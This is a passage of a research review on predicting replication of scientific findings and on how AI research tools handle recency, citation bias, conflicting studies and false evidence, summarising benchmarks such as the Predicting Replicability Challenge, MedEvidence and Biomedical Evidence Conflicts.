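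SCORE used both methods on a much larger set of 3,000 papers. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) checked the forecasts against 37 replications. The median accuracy was 73% for the markets and 68% for the deliberating groups. The Center for Open Science gives higher figures, 76% and 78%, because it reports the best result from several ways of scoring each method. Its summary also seems to swap the two figures, since the paper's abstract gives 76% for the markets and 78% for the groups. With only 37 claims, chance could move an accuracy of 73% by about 14 points in either direction. The New York Times (2026) also reports that the experts were right about three-quarters of the time, but it gives the number of replications as 132, which would make the estimate more reliable.

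Another measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that failed. It does not depend on a cutoff at 0.5. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Both SCORE methods had a median AUC of 0.76.

Forecasters did less well with research from the early Covid-19 pandemic. For *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2024), Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues recruited 88 beginners, nearly all undergraduates, and 98 people with more experience of judging research. After discussion, the beginners correctly classified 69% of the claims and the experienced participants 61%. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have been 66% accurate, since 19 of the 29 did. Scores on a quiz about statistics and research methods did not reliably predict who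 would forecast well.

The most recent test, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), used well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making, with a median of 1,039 citations. Sixteen of the 28 (57%) replicated. The market and the survey each predicted 18 outcomes correctly, two more than a forecaster who always predicted success would have. The market's Brier score was 0.22 and the survey's was 0.24 (lower is better), while answering 0.57 every time would have scored 0.245. Forecasters were again too optimistic, with an average market price of 0.70. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that running a replication is much more informative than predicting one.

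An AI research tool could use such forecasts, preferably after lowering them by about ten points. It will rarely have them, because they require dozens of people to read each paper, so the practical question is whether a machine can make the forecasts instead.

### Early promise and the SCORE machines

The first results from machines were encouraging. In 2020, Yang, Youyou and Uzzi published a model that predicted replication from a paper's text, with an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.78 on papers outside its training set. According to an abstract for the Metascience 2019 conference, they trained the model on 96 replicated studies and tested it on 317 others, and it did as well as prediction markets and better than individual reviewers.

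An overlapping team then used a similar model, trained on 388 replicated studies, to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) tried to repeat that work in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* and found duplicate papers in the training data. Duplicates can inflate a model's measured accuracy if copies of one paper end up in both training and testing. The model's scores also varied with features such as language style, which do not cause a finding to replicate. An author could therefore change a paper's score just by having a chatbot rewrite its prose.

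SCORE aimed to build something more dependable. Adam Russell, who conceived it at the US defence research agency DARPA, imagined a kind of credit score for science. Three teams built systems, using methods that included artificial markets in which programs trade with one another. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems matched the spread of human judgements modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. The teams had designed the systems to predict experts' judgements, partly because few replication results existed, so even a perfect system would have repeated the experts' mistakes.

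Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, tested one such artificial market with and without human traders. They trained its programs on 402 replications, using 41 features of each paper, and ran it on 30 SCORE claims. When the programs traded alone, every final price fell between 0.61 and 0.76, so the market predicted success for all 30 claims and was right about the 17 that replicated. With researchers trading alongside, it was right about 16. Neither version did noticeably better than a constant forecast of 0.5, which has a Brier score of 0.25. The published prices give scores of about 0.249 for the programs alone and 0.246 for the mixed market, although Chakravorti and colleagues emphasise that the mixed market had a lower average error in four of six disciplines.

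### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The best public evidence on newer systems comes from the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), a competition that ran in three rounds from October 2025 to June 2026. It gave each team the text of every claim, with its effect size and p-value where available, and hundreds of earlier replication results for training. Teams could use any automated method, including large language models. They had to estimate each claim's probability of replicating before the results became public.

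| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of claims | SCORE | SCORE | Health behaviour project |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate in the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points apart | 78% and 33% | 61% and 29% |

In the first round, every team did better than random numbers but worse than a constant prediction of 0.5. For the second round, the organisers released the first round's results as extra training data, and seven new teams joined. A preprint on the two rounds, also called *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. According to the preprint, the top models did as well as or better than earlier attempts to predict whether the same claims would replicate, depending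 on the comparison.

These scores slightly overstate the teams' forecasting skill. Each team could submit up to three sets of forecasts, and the organisers reported the best one, which they picked once they knew the outcomes.

Calibration also improved in the second round, though claims with the lowest forecasts replicated more often than predicted and those with the highest replicated less often. The Center for Open Science said automated prediction would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a viable way to evaluate research. The second-round forecasts were some way above that. A perfectly calibrated tool that gave the top-rated fifth of claims a 78% chance of replicating, the bottom fifth 33% and the rest about 55% would have scored about 0.23.

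### Why the third round went worse

The Center for Open Science attributes the weaker third round mainly to calibration. Teams had trained on rounds in which 52% and 55% of claims replicated, but the rate fell to 46% in the third, so their forecasts may have been about ten points too high on average. The third round also had only 41 claims, which came from a different source, the Replicability Project: Health Behavior.

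The fall in the replication rate cannot explain much of the teams' high Brier scores by itself. If every forecast is ten points too high, the score rises by 0.1 squared, or 0.01. That would raise a team's score from 0.245 to 0.255, but several teams had much higher scores.

The gap between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths shrank from 45 points to 32. The organisers describe this loss of resolution as modest, but resolution depends on squared distances, so the smaller gap contributes only about half as much to the score. By a rough calculation, this worsened the score about as much as the ten-point error did.

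Chance probably mattered too. A forecaster who gives every claim a probability of either 0.7 or 0.3, and is on the right side of 0.5 for 65% of claims in the long run, has an expected score of 0.23. This forecaster would still have about a one in ten chance of failing to beat 0.25 on 130 claims, and about a one in four chance on 41 claims. Some of the seven teams that missed the benchmark may therefore have had real skill.

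For a research tool, the change of source is the most worrying explanation. In the second round, teams could train on 132 results from the same programme that supplied the test claims. A tool that answers questions on any subject will usually have no such results to train on, so the third round is the better guide to how it would perform.

The Center for Open Science promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published it by early December. Its rules for the competition require teams to release detailed descriptions of their methods at the end. The best teams' descriptions do not seem to be public yet, so it is unclear whether those teams succeeded through better language models, better training data or better use of the p-value.

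### What the p-value can do alone

Findings with very low p-values replicate more often. In the data that Gordon and colleagues pooled, 74% of findings with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of significant findings with higher p-values. A rule that assigned probabilities of 0.74 to the first group and 0.28 to the second would have scored about 0.20 on those findings, the score the competition's organisers hoped for. But the rule would have an unfair advantage, because its probabilities come from the same findings it is scored on.

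Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, offer a fairer test. They use the original studies in a field to estimate how large its true effects are, correcting for journals' tendency to publish significant results. For a given p-value, they then work out which true effects could have produced it and average the chance that each would produce a significant result again.

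For example, suppose the true effect is half a standard error in nine out of ten studies and 2.8 standard errors in the tenth. A replication with the same sample size would succeed about 7% of the time for the small effects and 80% for the large ones. A result with p = 0.05 probably comes from a small effect, so it has a 21% chance of replicating. A result with p = 0.001 is much more likely to come from a large effect, so it has a 67% chance.

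Using real data, Vu and Faridani estimate that a finding with p = 0.05 has a 25% chance of replicating at the same sample size in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% in social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. For p = 0.01, the estimates are 40%, 37% and 23%, respectively.

They then adjusted the forecasts for the larger samples that replicators used and compared them with prediction markets on 70 studies. The p-value model scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220. The model did better in economics, the markets did better on the papers from *Nature* and *Science*, and they tied in psychology. The overall result is best read as a draw, which is still impressive for a formula that doesn't use the papers' text.

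The results for Covid-19 preprints were similar. A separate team ran a prediction market on them and set the opening prices from the p-values. Marcoci and colleagues report that the opening prices classified 76% of the 29 claims correctly, compared with 69% for the final prices after trading. The difference is only two claims, but trading did not bring a large improvement.

People do better in other comparisons. Holzmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, report how strongly replication success correlated with market prices and with p-values in four projects. The table omits the minus sign from the p-value correlations, which are negative because lower p-values go with more success.

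| Project | Market price | Original p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Experimental economics | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Online experiments | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The markets do better in three of the four projects. But this kind of correlation understates how well the p-value predicts replication, because it treats the step from 0.001 to 0.01 as much smaller than the step from 0.01 to 0.05, although both can matter a great deal.

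A finding that is unlikely to replicate can still be true. Vu and Faridani estimate that an economics result with p = 0.05 has a 16% chance of reflecting an effect close to zero. A failed replication of the same size would raise this only to 21%, while a successful one would lower it to 2%. A tool that forecasts a failed replication should therefore shrink the estimated effect rather than tell readers that the claim is probably wrong.

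### Sample size, surprise and wording

Much of what people know about whether a finding will replicate seems to come from its statistics. Marcoci and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with no special training read short descriptions of 27 studies and correctly predicted about 59% of the replication results. Others who also saw a measure of the strength of the evidence got about 67% right. Even researchers struggle when there are no earlier statistics to look at. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* covers 22 new hypotheses from another DARPA programme, for which no original p-value existed. The markets and surveys were right half of the time.

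Sample size matters mainly because it affects statistical power. Vu and Faridani found that differences in median sample size largely explain why just-significant results are more likely to replicate in some literatures than in others. Economics studies that use observational data to imitate an experiment tend to be large, and those with p = 0.05 have a 43% to 50% chance of replicating. A tool that has the p-value and the typical sample size in the field therefore has most of the inputs to this model.

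In the project that repeated 100 psychology studies, findings that raters had judged more surprising also replicated less often, as one would expect if surprising hypotheses are less likely to be true to begin with. The correlation was about −0.24, weaker than the p-value's 0.33. A language model could estimate from its training how surprising a claim is, but it may underestimate this for findings that became famous before it was trained.

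*The Language of Non Replicable Research* compares 299 studies and finds that a paper's wording improves predictions of replication beyond what other information about the paper provides. The objection from Mottelson and Kontogiorgos applies here too, since wording may reflect a writer's habits or field more than the quality of the study.

Language models can also stand in for an experiment's participants. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), researchers had models answer as participants and checked whether the original effect appeared. The models rarely reproduced effects that had failed to replicate with humans, and reproduced some of those that had replicated. But when the researchers made the models' answers less random, they hardly varied and the effects came out too large. The models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of what current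 ones could do.

It is still unclear whether machines' predictions improve on p-values alone. The Center for Open Science compared the competition's teams with constant answers, and in the first round also with random ones, but its published results don't include a rule based only on p-values. The teams had most of the p-values in the first round and still scored worse than a constant answer of 0.5, so either they used the p-values badly or p-values are less predictive for SCORE claims than for the laboratory experiments in earlier projects. Testing a p-value baseline on the same claims would help settle this.

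### Beyond the social sciences

These forecasts may not carry over to other fields. Experts were right only 30% of the time when they predicted the results of five replications of mouse studies in cancer biology, none of which succeeded. *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions* (2025), on biomedical experiments, cautions that the known predictors explain a modest amount of the variation and may not work across fields. Even the p-value can be a poor guide to replication, as it was for the first studies of genes and other risk factors described earlier.

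Scale Labs' *SciPredict* (2026) tests newer models on a related task, predicting the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The best models were about as accurate as human experts, but they could not distinguish their reliable predictions from their unreliable ones. That is a serious weakness for a tool that has to decide which findings to discount.

The rule based on Gordon and colleagues' data would give the invented back-pain trial, which has a p-value of about 0.02, a 28% chance of replicating. The 37% from the previous section is a better starting point because it comes from trials of treatments rather than experiments in psychology and economics.

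## Do AI research tools favour new papers or old ones?

AI research tools favour new papers at some steps and old ones at others. Language models that rank search results seem to move recent-looking text up the list, while models that cite from memory choose older and better-known papers than human authors do. In the search step, the balance between new and old depends largely on which papers a tool can open. These effects don't simply cancel out, because if the search misses the invented back-pain trial, a ranking model can't move it up the list.

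A preference for new papers is a recency bias only if relevance and quality don't justify it, so the age of a tool's citations is hard to interpret without a list of the papers it should have cited. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepER-Med* that the studies their medical research tool cited mostly date from 2015 to 2025, which they take as a sign of broad and recent coverage. It could also mean that the tool misses older work.

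### Which papers a tool can reach

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) compares five AI tools with an earlier systematic search led by Schultz. That search had found 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. In the summer of 2026, the team asked the tools to find the same literature. Together the tools found 57 of the articles, including 78% of those published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

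Lack of access explained most of what the tools missed. Two of the tools, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents that can use the browser on a researcher's own computer. When the team logged them in to a university library, the number of articles Codex found rose from 42 to 82, and the number Claude Code found rose from 15 to 79. Codex then found 72% of the articles from before 2000 and 74% of those since 2020, so its bias towards new work almost disappeared. Claude Code still favoured newer work, finding 39% of the older group and 93% of the newer one.

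Technical barriers, as well as subscriptions, limited access to articles. The journal *Weather* published 35 of the 102 articles, but its publisher offers issues from before about 2005 only as scanned images, which a text search cannot read. The tools found two of its 11 articles from that period, compared with seven of the 11 from the same period in other journals. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests.

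AI research tools can miss most of the relevant papers, even well-known ones. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave seven deep research agents (tools that search repeatedly before writing a report) the topics of 72 expert surveys on language models. The best agent found 21% of the papers the experts had cited, and three newer agents found at most 25%. When a tool leaves out three-quarters of the core literature, even a slight bias towards newer or older papers can change which side of a dispute it reports.

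### False dates on unchanged text

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether dates affect how models rank passages. They had seven models rank 100 passages for each of 129 search queries. They then put a false publication date in front of every passage, rising one year at a time from 1926 for the passage ranked first to 2025 for the one ranked last, and had the same model rank the list again. A model that ranked only by date, newest first, would have reversed the list.

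None came close to that, but the average date in the top ten became more recent for every model. In a second test, four of the models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. Fang and colleagues then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other one 2025, and had the models choose again.

| Model | Forward shift of the top ten, in years (two sets of queries) | Choices reversed by the dates |
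|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 3.9 and 4.8 | 25% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 2.8 and 2.2 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 and 2.8 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.8 and 1.5 | 8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.2 and 3.0 | – |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 and 1.9 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 and 1.4 | – |

Each place in the list corresponded to one year, so a shift of 4.8 years means that the passages in the new top ten came from an average of 4.8 places further down. The shift was smaller for larger models than for smaller ones from the same company.

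The ranking test is weaker evidence of a preference than it looks. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any change in its membership, even a random one, would make it newer. Fang and colleagues point to ranks 11 to 20, which could have become older but became newer for every model. A partial random shuffle could have the same effect there, because many more passages lie below those ranks than above them. Putting the same date on every passage would have shown how much of the movement was noise.

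The choice between two passages is a more direct test because only the dates changed. Some reversals may still be noise, since adding any text to a prompt can change a close decision. The 25% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how often dates alone changed that model's choice.

The passages were general web text, where a newer page is often the better one, and the models are all at least two years old. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with scientific papers and current models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) comes closest. It trained models to judge which of two research ideas would turn out better, and all but one of them strongly favoured the newer idea, though only on the easiest pairs. A tool could avoid much of the problem by hiding dates from its ranking model, although a paper's wording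 can still reveal its age.

### Citing from memory

Models show the opposite preference when they cite from memory. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing and removed the sentences that contained citations, one at a time. Six models wrote replacements and named real papers to cite. They had the title, the section heading and the sentences on either side, but no search tool. All 1,746 papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the missing sentences.

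Another model then labelled each original and replacement sentence as supporting the cited work, only mentioning it, or contrasting with it. "Contrasting" covers both disagreement and comparison with a rival method.

Human authors cited their newest and least-known sources in contrasting sentences. Those sources were 2.25 years old on average, compared with 2.9 years for sources cited in support. The sources in the models' contrasting sentences were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those in the human ones, a wider gap than for the other two kinds of sentence.

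The preference for popular papers was strongest in supporting sentences, where one model cited papers with about 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose. The gap was much smaller in contrasting sentences, where two models chose less-cited papers than the humans did. Liu and colleagues note that Algaba and colleagues found in 2025 that models share human citation habits but favour highly cited work even more.

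The models were also less critical. About 19% of the human citations were contrasting, compared with 11% to 17% of the models'. When the human sentence was contrasting, the model's replacement was too in only 35% to 51% of cases. In one example, the human text cited a 2024 paper as evidence that language models fail to make practical use of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. In its replacement, GPT-5.1 cited a 2023 paper and wrote that language models can show such abilities. A research tool that did the same would report a striking early result and leave out the later criticism.

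Part of the age gap exists because human authors writing in 2025 could cite papers that did not exist when the models were trained. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only cited works from before 2024. The age gap was still larger in contrasting sentences than in the others, by 0.4 to 1.0 years depending on the model, so the models' lack of access to newer papers does not explain all of the pattern.

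The method of counting may also overstate how much the models favour old papers. Liu and colleagues dropped references that they could not match to a database, which removed 18% of DeepSeek-V3.2's references and 60% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. In the samples they checked from two of the models, most of the dropped references were invented or had garbled titles. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that the number of invented references rises steeply with their stated publication year. If that holds here, the models' original references had recent dates more often than the remaining ones do.

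The effect of the lost references is unclear. When a second model did the labelling, the age gap in contrasting sentences was about 1.6 years for DeepSeek-V3.2, which lost the fewest references, and 1.5 years for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which lost the most.

Tools that search before they write depend less on memory, but search did not make GPT-5.1 more critical. With live web access, it wrote contrasting sentences for about 10% of a sample, whereas humans had done so for a third. Liu and colleagues do not report whether search led it to cite newer papers. Their results also come from one fast-moving field, and most of the six models were already well behind the best available when the study appeared.

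### How early results steer a search

A deep research agent gathers evidence in rounds. It reads a few papers, writes a new query based on them, and repeats this until it decides it has enough. Suppose the first papers it finds on the back-pain extract are favourable. Its next query might be about the best dose, which brings up more papers by people who think the extract works. The agent could then stop before searching for trials that found no benefit, and every citation in its report might still be accurate.

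Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured how much the ranking of search results can change what agents read. They scored every document in a fixed pool from −1 to +1 according to which side of a question it supported. Agents then searched the pool twice, once with supporting documents ranked first and once with opposing documents first. The table shows the difference between the two searches in the average score of the documents the agents read.

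| Test | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Questions from medical systematic reviews, four rounds of search | 0.24 |
| Debate topics, a public research agent's first two documents | 0.58 |
| Debate topics, up to five rounds | 1.07 |
| Debate topics, up to ten rounds | 0.96 |

The scale is two points long, so if every document is wholly for or wholly against a claim, a difference of 1 means that the share of supporting documents among those the agent read differs by 50 percentage points. The medical figure is less certain than the others, because a separate analysis of 200 other questions from the same collection gives a difference of only about 0.04.

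The tests with the public agent also show that the order of documents can change later searches. Xiao and colleagues began both searches in each pair with the same query and used the same random numbers, so only the order of the documents differed. By the fourth round, the queries differed in 64% of the pairs, and the agent had read a different sequence of documents in 75%.

Another 4,800 searches separated the effect of choosing documents from the effect of deciding when to stop. The agent either chose what to read or received documents at random, and either decided when to stop or continued for ten rounds. Agents that could stop did so after about five rounds. The effect of choosing documents was fairly consistent when the same question was run three times (0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The effect of stopping was barely consistent (0.10), so stopping early seems to add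 unpredictable variation more than it shifts results in one direction.

Xiao and colleagues sorted documents by viewpoint, which is more extreme than anything an ordinary search engine does, and they measured what the agents read rather than what the agents' reports concluded. But sorting by date or citations can come close to sorting by viewpoint when a field's findings have changed over time. In the research on fish and ocean acidification, the prominent early papers found large effects and most later ones found little effect. An agent would probably have started with evidence of large effects if it read the most-cited papers first, and with evidence of little effect if it read the newest first.

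A lopsided search can be corrected if the tool records how likely it was to open each document. If a pool has five supporting and five opposing papers, and the agent is four times as likely to pick a supporting one, ten picks would typically give eight supporting and two opposing, for an average score of +0.6. Counting each supporting pick as a quarter of a pick brings the average back to zero, the true balance of the pool. A more elaborate version, which also predicts the scores of unread papers, reduced the difference between the two orderings by 39% for the medical questions and 87% for the public agent. The correction needs a known pool of documents, so it can't show what an open web search has missed.

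### Weighting papers by date on purpose

Some designers favour new papers deliberately, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. A tool that follows citation links will keep arriving at old, famous papers whether or not they answer the question. In *Structurally-bounded Agentic Graph Exploration for Evidence-Grounded Scholarly DeepSearch* (2026), Hazra, Layek and colleagues counter this by giving each link from one paper to another the weight

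support × age^(−0.5)

where support is the share of the citing paper's main claims that the cited paper backs up, and age is the cited paper's age in years. A one-year-old paper keeps its full weight, a four-year-old paper gets half and a 16-year-old paper a quarter. A four-year-old paper that supports every claim therefore ties with a one-year-old paper that supports half of them.

The formula helps recent papers that others have already cited. It does not help a trial published last month, which has no citations linking to it and so can score only if the initial text search finds it. Hazra and colleagues report that their system found more of the relevant papers than two deep research agents, but their comparisons do not include a version without the age term, so they do not show whether the term helped. One variant, labelled "Recency", changes only the year from which the system counts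 a paper's age.

Tools that match text rather than follow links may need the opposite correction. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) reports that two review-writing systems, which select papers by similarity, retrieved relatively many recent papers with few citations. Its own system also selects by citation counts and recent popularity, which brings in more influential older work. All the systems' selections still differed significantly from those of human authors.

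The clearest test of date weighting found no benefit. Basseri, Protopapas and colleagues (2026), in *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals*, collected 14,735 sentences from review papers in astrophysics, earth science and planetary science. Their system had to pick out the papers that each sentence cited from a collection of about 52,600. They began with a ranking by similarity of text, then blended in a second ranking by recency or by citation count, using the score

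*w*₁ / (60 + similarity rank) + *w*₂ / (60 + second rank)

where the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the influence of each ranking. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a paper that ranks tenth for similarity and first for recency overtakes the most similar paper if that one ranks 40th for recency.

Basseri and colleagues varied the weights in steps of 0.1. Adding recency or citation count generally made the system find fewer of the right papers, and the best blends only matched the original ranking. So among papers with similar content, the reviewer was no more likely to have chosen the newer or more cited ones.

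The result depends on treating the review authors' choices as correct. They often cite the paper that first established a fact, which is right for crediting a discovery but not always for stating the current evidence. A user who asks whether a treatment works needs the latest good trials, and the study did not test date weighting on that task. It does show that developers should not assume a recency boost is harmless.

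### When newer papers deserve preference

The best reason to prefer a newer document is that it takes account of the older one. An updated systematic review usually includes the earlier trials and adds those published since, so a tool that finds both versions should normally rely on the update. Treating them as independent reviews would count the same trials twice. A retraction notice also has to outrank the paper it withdraws, however often that paper has been cited.

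In both cases, the reason to prefer the newer document is its link to the older one, and the date is only a rough substitute for that link. Last month's back-pain trial is newer than the review of eight trials but does not include their results. Ranking by date would treat the trial and a proper update of the review alike, although only the update replaces the old review. A tool that records which documents update, correct or retract others could rank the right ones higher without boosting every new paper.

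Recent work also deserves preference when the world has changed, as it has for aspirin's use in preventing first heart attacks, or when a field moves so fast that old results no longer describe current methods. The age of the papers researchers cite gives a rough idea of a field's speed. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) found that papers on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, cited work that was 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years in the neighbouring area of evaluation metrics. About 62% of citations in the reward model papers were to work less than two years old, compared with 47% in the metrics papers.

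A tool could use such figures to set a different age penalty for each field, but it would then also copy each field's oversights. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* interprets the tendency of reward-model research to cite recent work partly as a sign of fast progress and partly as evidence that researchers are overlooking useful work from before language models became popular. Ignoring papers from 2015 does little harm when the question is how well last year's models perform. But older papers may explain how to tell whether a scoring method works at all, and a tool that penalised them for their age would make researchers even more likely to overlook them.

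## How well do AI tools judge weak, conflicting and retracted studies?

AI tools usually read a study accurately but often give it the wrong weight. In a 2025 test, even the best model disagreed with human reviewers on more than a third of questions when given the same trials. Models readily accept false evidence that looks like research, and they miss most retractions unless they check online. Sticking to outdated advice is a less common error, at least when the model is given the newer guidance.

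### The same trials, a different conclusion

To test judgement separately from search, a benchmark has to give the model the right papers. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) does this with MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Annotators picked out statements in each review's abstract that compared a treatment with a control, and turned each one into a question about whether an outcome was higher or lower with the treatment. The possible answers were "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data".

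The annotators then collected the studies behind each answer. They kept a question only if the studies that reported usable numbers made up at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis, so that a model could in principle reach the same conclusion.

Of the 24 models tested, DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers on 62% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60%. Models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to choose a more definite answer that seemed plausible. Prompting them to consider each study's design and level of evidence didn't solve the problem. Extra training on medical texts didn't help and usually made models less accurate.

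Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scepticism towards poor studies. They note that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, but only 41% of the time when none did. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a study counted as agreeing only if DeepSeek V3 reached the review's conclusion from that study alone. If the model misread a study, the study counted as disagreeing, and the model would probably misread it again in the main test. The models' tendency to avoid answering "uncertain effect" is better evidence, since it does not depend on this measure of agreement.

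These models are well over a year old, and there seem to be no public MedEvidence scores for 2026 models. Newer systems have taken a harder test, in which they must also find the studies. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) asked agents questions from Cochrane reviews while blocking access to the reviews. They split each answer into single facts and calculated an F1 score, which is high only if the facts match the review and cover most of its conclusion. The best of the eight systems in the main test scored 0.34 out of 1, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.41.

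Of the 20 runs that Jung and colleagues examined closely, 18 had faults in how the agent combined the evidence, such as overstating the certainty of very uncertain findings. Only six had faults in finding or choosing sources. The F1 score is a harsh measure, though, because it falls when the agent makes a true statement that the review doesn't support.

Jung and colleagues also tested products that the public and doctors use, this time without blocking the reviews. At least one fact contradicted the Cochrane review in 56% of Google AI Overview's answers and 51% of those from OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians. These percentages are hard to interpret because two doctors who labelled the same facts agreed only 69% of the time. If an automated judge wrongly marked 3% of facts as contradictions, 46% of answers with 20 facts would contain at least one such error.

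*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which covers research on microbes and cancer, tested models on a narrower task. All of them rated the strength of evidence much as experts did, but they tended to list the same limitations as one another, while different experts noticed different ones. It may be easier for a model to rate a study than to adjust its conclusion to fit the rating.

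### When studies disagree

In the invented back-pain example, a tool has to decide whether the extract's concentration explains why the new trial and the older review disagree. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement with 3,602 questions, each with a fixed set of two to four abstracts. Human reviewers confirmed which of four categories each question belonged to.

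| Category | The abstracts | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | Agree or add to one another | Combines the findings |
| Apparent conflict | Seem to disagree, but differences in cells, patients or other conditions explain why | Gives the conclusion for the condition named in the question |
| Substantive conflict | Disagree without anything in them to explain it | Chooses the better-supported conclusion and mentions the opposing findings |
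| Insufficient evidence | Do not establish the relationship in question | Says that the question remains open |

The benchmark scores whether the model names the right category and whether its answer does what that category requires, with claims that the abstracts support and no contradictions. It also scores whether the answer's main conclusion agrees with the one the reviewers chose. Models answered each question twice, once without help and once with the correct category and instructions for handling it.

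The table gives the percentage of questions each model passed. All columns except the first show results with that help.

| Model | Right category | Sound answer, all questions | Agrees with reviewers, all questions | Sound answer, substantive conflicts | Agrees with reviewers, substantive conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 78 | 82 | 81 | 45 | 34 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 79 | 78 | 79 | 27 | 19 |
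| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 75 | 79 | 78 | 24 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 62 | 76 | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 62 | 70 | 69 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59 | 68 | 70 | 4 | 12 |
| MedGemma-27B | 57 | 54 | 64 | 2 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50 | 52 | 61 | 2 | 7 |

Telling a model that studies conflict does little to help it choose between them. On substantive conflicts, doing so raised the average score for sound answers by 10 percentage points, but agreement with the reviewers rose by only 0.9 points. The models took a position more often, but they also gave more reasons that the abstracts did not support and more often reversed their conclusion when listing its limitations.

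An automated analysis of 5,376 answers that disagreed with the reviewers on substantive conflicts attributed 69% to models not choosing a conclusion and only 1.5% to models misunderstanding the evidence. Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a side more often than the other models. In 42% of its failures, it chose a conclusion that one of the abstracts supported but the reviewers had not chosen.

Some of this hedging may be reasonable. For example, one question is about how the hormone ANP affects renin, which helps to control blood pressure. Some rat studies report that ANP stimulates renin, and others that it inhibits it. The reviewers chose inhibition, but a careful scientist might not choose either answer. Hedging is harder to defend when a randomised trial contradicts preliminary work, and Zhang and colleagues report that models often mentioned such a trial only among the limitations.

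The scores probably understate what current models can do. GPT-6.1 Terra ran with reasoning turned off, and Gemini 3.6 Flash ran with it set to minimal. The automated judge may also have been strict. In a sample of answers on substantive conflicts, it counted 15% as agreeing with the reviewers, while a second judge counted 24%.

For new findings, the errors in naming the category may matter more. On average, the models labelled 35% of substantive conflicts as apparent, and 30% of apparent conflicts as compatible. A tool that made the first mistake with the back-pain evidence would report that the concentrated extract works and the ordinary one doesn't. It would then not discount the trial, because it would have attributed the disagreement to the difference between the extracts.

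### False evidence at face value

An implausible claim needs stronger evidence than a plausible one, but plausibility has little effect on how models treat a study. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took questions and trial reports from MedEvidence and replaced the treatment's name with made-up words, unrelated medical treatments, objects such as SIM cards, or toxic substances such as mustard gas. Nine models mostly accepted the altered trials and drew the conclusions that the original trials supported.

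Without the trial reports, the same models were more often uncertain about the absurd treatments, so they contained some relevant knowledge but did not apply it when given the reports. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, each model answered "uncertain" at most 13 percentage points more often for the absurd treatments than for the real ones.

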